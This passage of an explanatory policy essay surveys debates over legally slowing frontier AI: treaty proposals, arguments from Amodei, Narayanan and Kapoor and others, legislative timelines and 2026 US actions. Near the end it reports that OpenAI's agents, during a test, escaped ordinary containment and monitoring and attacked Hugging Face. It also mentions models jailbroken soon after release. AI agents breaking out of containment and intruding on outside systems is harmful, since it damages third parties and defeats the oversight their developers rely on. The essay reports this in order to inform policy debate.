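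Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful technology and the American lead, and would give governments surveillance powers that they could abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. In November 2025, they believed the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, and warned that delay could undermine it. Its limits apply mainly to training, so it has to start before anyone has trained a model that can automate much of AI research. If Amodei is right that this automation has begun, the treaty may already need controls on how companies use existing models, which Scher and colleagues regard as more invasive.

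### Whether weak rules help or hinder a halt

People who want a halt disagree about whether to campaign for anything less. None expects an incident-reporting law to stop a superintelligence, and those who support such laws value them mainly for what they make possible later. A government can't enforce a halt unless it knows who has the chips, and a modest registration law would start to provide that information. An agency that now sets voluntary standards could later run inspections. Published tests and protection for whistleblowers make it more likely that the public hears about frightening behaviour in time to demand something stronger. Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty this way, starting with transparency measures, as earlier arms-control agreements did.

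Others fear that weak rules give false comfort and use up political will. Campaigning for a disclosure law takes time away from campaigning for a ban, and there may not be many years left. Legislators who have just passed an AI law may also feel that they have dealt with AI. A duty to publish safety plans could make this worse, since most frontier companies already publish them and can drop them when they become inconvenient. Sanders and Casar make a related complaint about voluntary promises in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but in the sponsors' view, none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise by September. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, which weakens the charge only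 slightly.

There is little evidence on whether small laws lead to large ones. Psychologists have studied whether a person who agrees to a small request will then agree to a larger one, though legislatures may behave differently from individuals. Beaman and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, with some showing the opposite effect.

The dispute matters less when a weak bill and a strong one are not competing for the same votes or debating time. Sobel, for example, sponsors the British ban but also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Six days after he introduced the ban, the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for proportionate regulation and a single AI regulator. Where bills do compete, campaigners could ask whether a halt would need what the weaker one provides. A halt would need chip registers,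 trained inspectors and safe channels for whistleblowers, but would gain little from another published safety plan.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei opposes a halt because of AI's benefits and the race with authoritarian states, and also because he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, so he rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks can become very small.

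AI's medical benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt lasting decades could lead to many millions of deaths that AI would have prevented. The exemption for specialised systems would prevent some of these deaths, but nobody knows how much medical progress depends on the general models whose development the treaty would halt.

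Whether a halt is feasible is partly a question of fact, and for now the evidence favours Amodei. Neither bill has become law, and the American president opposes international control. But political support can change quickly. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense even in slowing down, and he now wants a law requiring it.

Several other parts of the disagreement are factual. Nobody knows how many years alignment will take, whether China would accept a deal, or whether inspectors could detect a secret project. It is also unclear whether researchers learn more from a long study of today's models or from a series of more capable ones. Negotiations could at least test whether China is willing, so there is a reason to start them whatever one thinks of a pause.

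People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose building a superintelligence today carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each year of safety research cut the chance by a third. Someone willing to accept 10% would wait a little under two years, while someone who insisted on 1% would wait more than seven. If research instead cut the chance by four-fifths each year, both would be satisfied within two years, so their different standards would hardly affect policy.

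Lifland and Amodei both want the risk to be very small, and they seem to disagree mostly about how long that takes. Scher and colleagues may disagree with Amodei about how much risk is acceptable. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and quote his past estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. He kept building AI despite that risk, which might mean that he tolerates more risk than they do, or only that he expects less careful companies to build it if Anthropic stops. Evidence about China and rival companies could help test the second explanation, but it could not settle how to weigh patients who would die during a halt against a chance of everyone dying, or whether a company may take that chance on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

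## The view that slowing AI by law is unnecessary or harmful

Amodei, the AI Futures Project and Sanders disagree about how much to slow AI, but they all think slowing it would help. Some critics believe that AI spreads slowly enough for society to stay in control without legal limits on its pace. Others might accept restrictions later but think governments don't yet know enough to write good ones. The most hostile critics argue that a law to slow AI could increase the danger. The same person can hold more than one of these opinions, but each needs a different answer.

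### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that slowing AI is unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight Institute essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and under human control.

Their forecast rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them well. Research can advance quickly while the later stages barely speed up. For example, factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Electricity did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

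Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as by scoring their risk of committing a crime, and found that most used statistical techniques that were several decades old. Some hospitals tried a more complex tool, made by the company Epic, to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

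Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the study still shows that many people can try a product without using it for much of their work.

On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to change the world. They accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but they would concentrate on denying AI systems power. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on making it want the right things, because they assume that a capable enough system will gain power. An organisation can limit an AI agent's power by giving it access only to the files its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing a circuit breaker that stops it when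 it crosses a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this unprompted, because an agent that nobody can control makes too many expensive errors. They also expect reckless systems to fail in minor jobs first. If a robot steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly, the owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

They think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. If they are right, a legal limit on the speed of research targets the wrong stage. They also object to basing such a limit on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial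 beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

As a review in Jotwell points out, the two oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also think regulators know how to stop companies from cutting corners on safety to beat their rivals, having done it with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poor safety record, and it fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo.

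### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but not about the danger. He thought AI's effects on jobs looked normal so far, but that new risks from hacking and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026). They acknowledged that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company, so they rely on resilience to counter misuse.

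Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs which search automatically for security flaws have for years worked on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders used the programs too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The spread of the internet was rougher, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the AI transition to be rough too unless governments invest in defence.

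Trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands would, in their view, gain "a few months" at most. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government determined to stop powerful models from spreading would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

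A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that limits on access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This brings them closer to supporters of modest pacing than the titles of their essays suggest.

They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's proposed statute would probably be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Their complaint about unilateral power therefore applies more strongly to executive orders than to legislation.

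Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he did not believe any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

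The talk and the May essay both came before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan was still defending the general view in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). OpenAI's agents did their damage during development, which is some evidence against the view that the risks come mainly from deployment. But the attack also supports the kinds of protection Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because OpenAI failed at ordinary containment and monitoring, and Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion.

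### Why self-improvement would change the argument

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that AI will probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be so capable that present judgements about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. It also denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, or that people could control it without aligning it.

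The history of electrification offers little reassurance here, because the loop depends on AI companies using their own models, not on hospitals or insurers adopting them. The companies can start on the day a model finishes training. Narayanan himself said in Seoul that software engineers and AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt to AI before other professions did. Slow adoption elsewhere could even make the problem harder to see, since the economy would look normal while the most important change happened inside a few companies.

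This reply shows only that the argument from slow adoption can't rule out explosive self-improvement, and Narayanan more or less grants that in his condition. The remaining disagreement is about how likely such an explosion is. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do little harm if their assumptions are wrong, and they advise governments to prepare better for changing course. To follow this advice, governments would need people and information they mostly lack today.

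### Building government capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make that readiness the main aim of policy. They assume that AI might change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody can predict what it will do or how best to manage it. They assume too that AI's military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that governments need years to develop the ability to oversee it competently. They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and prepare intensively to make good ones.

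The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock want governments to spend on preparation: "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital." They argue that the stakes would justify a measure's cost to taxpayers even if it had only a 5% chance of helping. They are much less willing to hinder innovation. Their programme includes reports from AI companies to the government, outside audits, better pay for government experts and stronger protection against the theft of models. The burden on companies can be tiny. They say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

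They distrust early restrictions because governments have predicted technology so poorly. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying DeepSeek-R1. That figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have looked badly dated. Winter and Bullock propose that Congress leave such definitions to an agency, which can revise them without a new statute.

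One objection is that officials who gain powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting rules and skilled staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could use those to punish its opponents. This is a sensible precaution, but in a real emergency officials might understand exactly what was going wrong inside a company and have no authority to stop it.

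The strategy also depends on recognising when the time for preparation is over. In *Radical Optionality*, published in April, Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Someone who agrees with him could accept everything in the essay and still support a pacing law today.

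### The Institute for Progress on pacing

In August the Institute for Progress identified three claims in the July letter from AI company employees: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to pace it would be a good response.

The institute found reasonable support for the claim about automation. In an Anthropic project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. The evidence that models can write research code is stronger than the evidence that they can judge which experiments are worth running, and much of the evidence about judgment comes from Anthropic.

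The institute was less sure how much automation would speed up AI itself. In a shorter version for general readers, Fist and Khan explain that a shortage of computing power could slow progress, and that each advance might take more research effort than the last. Companies could then need a huge number of AI researchers just to keep improving AI at the present rate. Models might also keep getting better at mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, without getting much better at messier work.

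The data available in August were mixed. Anthropic's Mythos models scored above the earlier trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration. OpenAI has since published its record of pretraining loss, which strengthens the case for a speed-up but does not show how much of it is due to automated research.

The institute concluded that the danger was plausible enough to justify preparation but not an immediate slowdown. It proposed that officials identify which kinds of automated research were likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power into serving customers, building applications, or making AI and society safer. This resembles the AI Futures Project's compute floors, except that it would begin only when a threshold was crossed and would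 let AI improve much faster than it does now. The institute wants only to prevent a jump the size of Claude Mythos every day.

Until then, it would accept only measures that deal with serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the use of existing AI, and are worth having even if the danger never appears. They should also not disadvantage careful companies or countries, or create powers that a government is likely to misuse.

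A reader of Fist and Khan's version noticed a tension in the plan. It seeks to extend the American lead in AI to give the United States more time to manage the risks, but keeping a lead may require the rapid internal research that the plan is meant to restrain. The institute would extend the lead mostly through chip controls and protection against theft. These measures could hold rivals back without speeding up American companies, which reduces the tension but doesn't fully remove it.

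The thresholds are a bigger problem, because the institute has yet to say what they should be. It asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities kept growing exponentially, but does not answer. If large jumps came every week, a threshold that only started an official review would be useless. Congress would have to decide on the response beforehand, and so write at least part of a restrictive law before the evidence for it was complete.

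### Salib's case for imperfect laws

People who want to wait for better rules usually assume that they will come. Salib (2025) disputes this in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is sceptical of most AI regulation, but he was puzzled that writers who wanted targeted laws against AI catastrophes kept opposing the ones proposed.

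His main example was New York's RAISE Act, which had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature. The version he discussed applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the warning about poorly targeted laws in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, had objected that the bill's terms were vague and its penalties ill-judged, that the state's lawyers were overstretched, and that there were too few qualified auditors.

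Salib did not dispute these criticisms but thought they applied to practically any law. Every statute contains some vague words, and every regulator has a limited budget. To justify opposing a bill, he thought, critics would have to describe a better one and give some reason to think Congress would pass it.

The choice can be put as a simple inequality. If an available law has value V<sub>now</sub>, a better one would have value V<sub>later</sub>, and the better one has probability p of passing, then waiting makes sense only if

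pV<sub>later</sub> > V<sub>now</sub>

Suppose the available law would prevent 40% of some harm and a better one would prevent 60%. Waiting for the better law is worthwhile only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of passing. Even that threshold is too low, because it ignores any harm in the meantime and assumes that passing the first law rules out the second. Salib rejects that assumption because Congress can override state laws whenever it agrees on something better.

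Frazier would probably answer that businesses reorganise around an early law and then defend it, which would make the better law less likely to pass. But events since June 2025 have mostly supported Salib. New York and California now have transparency laws for frontier AI, and Congress has still not passed an equivalent. Winter and Bullock agree with Salib on this point. They describe state laws as second best but oppose any attempt to remove them before a federal replacement exists.

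Salib's argument is strongest for laws like RAISE, which let companies choose their own precautions. It gives less support to a ban or a long pause, where a mistake would do far more harm. He also praised the $100 million threshold for exempting small companies, but Winter and Bullock think DeepSeek made that kind of threshold obsolete. The inequality also changes completely if V<sub>now</sub> is negative, meaning the available law would do more harm than no law.

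### How regulation could raise the risk

Some people who fear human extinction from AI have also feared that regulation would bring it closer, partly because a law may require the wrong precautions. A legislature that wants to keep people in charge might require a human to approve every decision an AI system makes. In the original Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the human would usually approve decisions without really checking them. If the law gave companies no credit for better safeguards, such as monitoring or automatic shutdowns, they would have less reason to develop them.

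A law that held developers responsible for all misuse could also make systems more dangerous. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the customer is a marketer or a fraudster. To find out which, a developer might give its system access to the customer's search history and private files. The system would then have more information to leak and more power if it went wrong.

Licences and reporting duties also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they may leave fewer developers in the market. More products would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would have the deep access they need to find such flaws. Some large companies will lobby for such rules to keep out competitors.

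Governments can misuse power over AI as well. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In their May essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI controls would permanently expand what officials may forbid people to build or publish. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute in which the Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

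A restriction can cut off more people than it targets, as the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows. Schneier reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including any Americans who were using the model to find and repair security flaws.

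Finally, a law might slow careful developers and leave careless ones alone. The usual example is China, but the same could happen with companies that hide their work or move abroad. Suppose a rule cuts the risk from each unit of AI development by half, but drives a share s of that development to places where each unit is three times as risky as it was before the rule. Compared with an original risk of 1, the new total is

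0.5(1 − s) + 3s = 0.5 + 2.5s

which exceeds 1 when s is greater than 0.2. A rule that made regulated companies twice as safe would therefore increase the overall danger if more than a fifth of development escaped it. A rule that leaves chips idle might also cause a jump in capabilities when it ends.

These are good reasons to reject particular rules, but they don't all apply to the same ones. An incident-reporting law won't send a laboratory abroad, and a law that lets companies choose their own precautions is unlikely to lock in a bad method. The AI Futures Project's limits on computing power would restrict the largest companies most, and the cost of training a frontier model already keeps most small companies out. The risk of driving development elsewhere is a serious objection to a strict national pause, though how serious depends on how far behind the less careful developers are.

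Fear of government power can also be a reason to legislate. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that officials can intervene without an AI statute, and companies then have little way to predict when they will. A statute could set out what officials must prove, limit how long an order lasts and let a company challenge it in court. A badly written statute might do none of this, which is one reason Winter and Bullock want the government to hire people who understand AI before it needs them.

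People sometimes argue that lobbying and abuse of power should count for more than loss of control, because they are certain and loss of control is speculative. But an uncertain danger can still be close. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2028 can't consistently dismiss the consequences as too remote to legislate for, though someone who expects that to take several decades has much better grounds for waiting.

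## How fast governments have acted

Governments have now passed enough AI laws to test the complaint that law is too slow, which usually rests on a general impression of legislatures, against dates. The speed of lawmaking matters to anyone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2028, because it limits how much law a government can make before then.

### Four AI laws from proposal to enforcement

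| Law | Proposed | Passed | Duties start | Penalties possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | Bans: February 2025. General-purpose models: August 2025. High-risk systems: December 2027 and August 2028, postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 | Bans: August 2025. General-purpose models: August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025, signed the same month | January 2026 | January 2026 |
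| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025, signed in December | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | By early June 2026, signed on 6 July | 2027, under the state's usual rule for new laws | Not before the duties start |

The Illinois dates come from *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WGLT, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the postponed European dates.

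SB 53 took about a year to get from proposal to first duties. The RAISE Act will have taken 22 months, and the AI Act took 45. If the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months, it grows a little over threefold in a year, about ninefold in 22 months and more than eightyfold in 45. This growth matters most for rules that depend on what models can do, and less for rules like the AI Act's ban on social scoring by governments, which doesn't go out of date when agents improve.

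The European rules on general-purpose models are a better test of speed, because the 2021 proposal was not written with such models in mind. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators then had to rework a bill already under negotiation. The duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the European Commission could first impose fines for breaking them after 44 months.

The EU amended the AI Act much faster than it wrote it. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. Postponing a duty is easier than creating one because it doesn't require inspectors or technical standards.

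California's one-year figure also understates how long the state took to act. Its legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Unlike SB 53, that bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of the state's members of Congress had written to Newsom calling the dangers behind SB 1047 "hypothetical".

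CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the American states: the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". A willing legislature therefore needs roughly a year to write into law what companies have already promised. This is much weaker evidence of how long a legislature would need to impose rules that companies oppose.

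Some of the delay in AI law comes from drafters who doubt that anyone could yet do what the law requires, and faster voting would not remove that delay. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, for example, a draft of SB 53 required annual audits only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped them. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition the signed text made it optional. Only Illinois made audits compulsory.

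### Cases where governments moved quickly

Senate leaders introduced the first version of the CARES Act, the main American relief law of the COVID-19 pandemic, on 19 March 2020. Congress passed it and the president signed it eight days later. Small businesses could apply for loans within another week, and the first payments reached households in mid-April.

Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the emergency was real, and the law mostly handed out money through existing banks and agencies. A law to slow frontier AI has neither advantage, because it imposes costs on a few rich companies that can lobby against it and needs inspectors who have yet to be trained. Speed also led to losses from fraud, which the Government Accountability Office, the federal spending auditor, later estimated at between $100 billion and $135 billion for the pandemic unemployment programmes.

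The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, is a closer comparison because it restricts a product. Legislators added it to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people around New Year 2026. The ban began to apply about eleven months later, on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

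Legislators added the ban to a bill already under consideration, which let them skip the slowest stages. The ban also covers a narrow practice that few politicians would defend, and companies can comply without waiting for a technical standard. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to define.

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, describes the measure in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. An interim final rule takes effect first and collects public comments afterwards. The Commerce Department can work this way because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual procedure. Congress had done the slow work eight years earlier. (How much the rule holds back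 Chinese developers is a separate matter.)

The fastest case was the order that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government issued it on Friday 12 June, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). By the early hours of Saturday, ABC News had reported that Anthropic had complied (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode took three weeks from the models' release to the reversal.

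### Emergency and export powers

The order to Anthropic shows how broadly a government can apply an old power. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals living there. These included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026).

Export controls govern only who may have access to a model, so they can't require a company to test it, publish the results or train the next one more slowly. The order left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models, including for AI research.

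The directive's legal basis is also uncertain. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic obeyed while disputing the government's reasons, so the episode did little to show what a court would allow.

Courts can reject an emergency measure long after it takes effect. President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act did not authorise them. By then, the first of those tariffs had been in force for about a year. A measure that survives for a year might be enough for a government that wants to slow AI for a few months, but it isn't enough for one that wants a lasting limit.

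### Executive orders

A president can sign an executive order in a day, but the order mainly directs federal agencies. It can impose a new duty on a company only if a statute already gives the president that power.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. The rule required only information, but the department had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, nearly 15 months after Biden issued it.

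Trump's administration had a similar chance in 2026. CSIS reports that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April led the White House to consider government review before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". An order followed quickly, in June, but it only invited companies to share their models with the government in advance and could not compel them to do so. In the same period CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, reached voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

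### Rules made by agencies

Under delegated rule-making, a legislature sets the purpose of a law and lets officials fill in or revise the details. For example, the AI Act allows the Commission to change the compute threshold for systemic risk without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states may object.

California kept more of this power for its legislature. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But a state department will only recommend new definitions each year, starting in 2027, and legislators have to enact them.

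An agency can compel only what its statute allows. Most American agencies must also publish a proposal, answer comments and be ready to defend the final rule in court. The chip rule and Biden's reporting rule both came from the Commerce Department, but the chip rule took effect before anyone could comment on it, while the reporting rule never took effect. Supporters of a frontier AI law should therefore pay as much attention to the procedure a regulator must follow as to the powers it should have.

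### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company would set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and would give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders would assess each company, and a committee of its board would review reports on the controls.

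"Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The signatories announced no means of enforcement and at first set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

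If the companies meet the first deadline, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing. California's draft would have taken until 2030. But "auditor" may mean different things in the two cases. A company that chooses its own auditor can also choose what the auditor sees. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also quotes a description of the whole accord as "nonbinding".

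The Accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline, but a company that misses it might still suffer. The government showed in June that it could take a company's best models off the market in a day, and no company would want to be the only one of six without an auditor. This pressure works only while the president cares about the promise, and a company can't appeal against it as it could a fine.

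### Laws with triggers or expiry dates

A legislature can also pass a law before it is needed, as Congress would if it adopted Anthropic's proposal to extend unemployment benefits automatically. Such a law can require anything that an ordinary statute can, but it takes effect only in circumstances that legislators foresaw and officials can measure.

Expiry dates make it easier to pass a strong law quickly, because opponents know that it will end unless legislators renew it. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. Legislators have to vote to keep a law that is due to expire, but they may not review it sceptically. With a limit on AI development, the larger risk may be that legislators let it lapse, since AI companies would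 have several years to organise against renewal.

### Three bills before Congress

The United States still has no federal statute on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the House of Representatives over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that week that three Senate proposals had no timetable for a vote. Later that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's AI task force, which were less than two years old.

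Stronger proposals had appeared by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan). The least prescriptive of the three, it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check companies.
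- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff). Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations.
- **SAFE AI Act** (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

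The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. Under the draft, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft is also the only bipartisan proposal, since Maloy is a Republican.

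Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by that year. Hashim and colleagues call the delay "a very, very long wait". However, the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately.

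That exception makes the draft considerably better than its main start date suggests. An official can halt a model with some evidence of danger and a way to deliver an order. Limiting the growth of capabilities takes more preparation, because officials need a measure of capability, trained staff and knowledge of what each company is doing. The 18 months are partly a fair estimate of how long this preparation takes. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for evaluators now and requiring companies to admit them before the standards are ready.

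But a bill must pass first. All three proposals and the bill to ban superintelligence lapse in early January, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### Whether laws in force have changed what companies do

Passing a law quickly does little good if companies don't change their behavior in response. There is limited evidence so far on whether they do, and much of it comes from California.

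Before SB 53, companies decided when to publish safety information and what to include. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that an earlier version of the bill would have required them to assess the risks of models they used only internally and publish the results, which no major developer was doing. The final law instead requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to state officials, so the public can't tell how much has changed.

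The public evidence on compliance with California's SB 53 is not encouraging. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of failing to do so for its latest models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

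The attack on Hugging Face came six months after California's law took effect. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local explains that the duty covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents had been taking a test. The law was in force in time, but its scope was too narrow to require a report.

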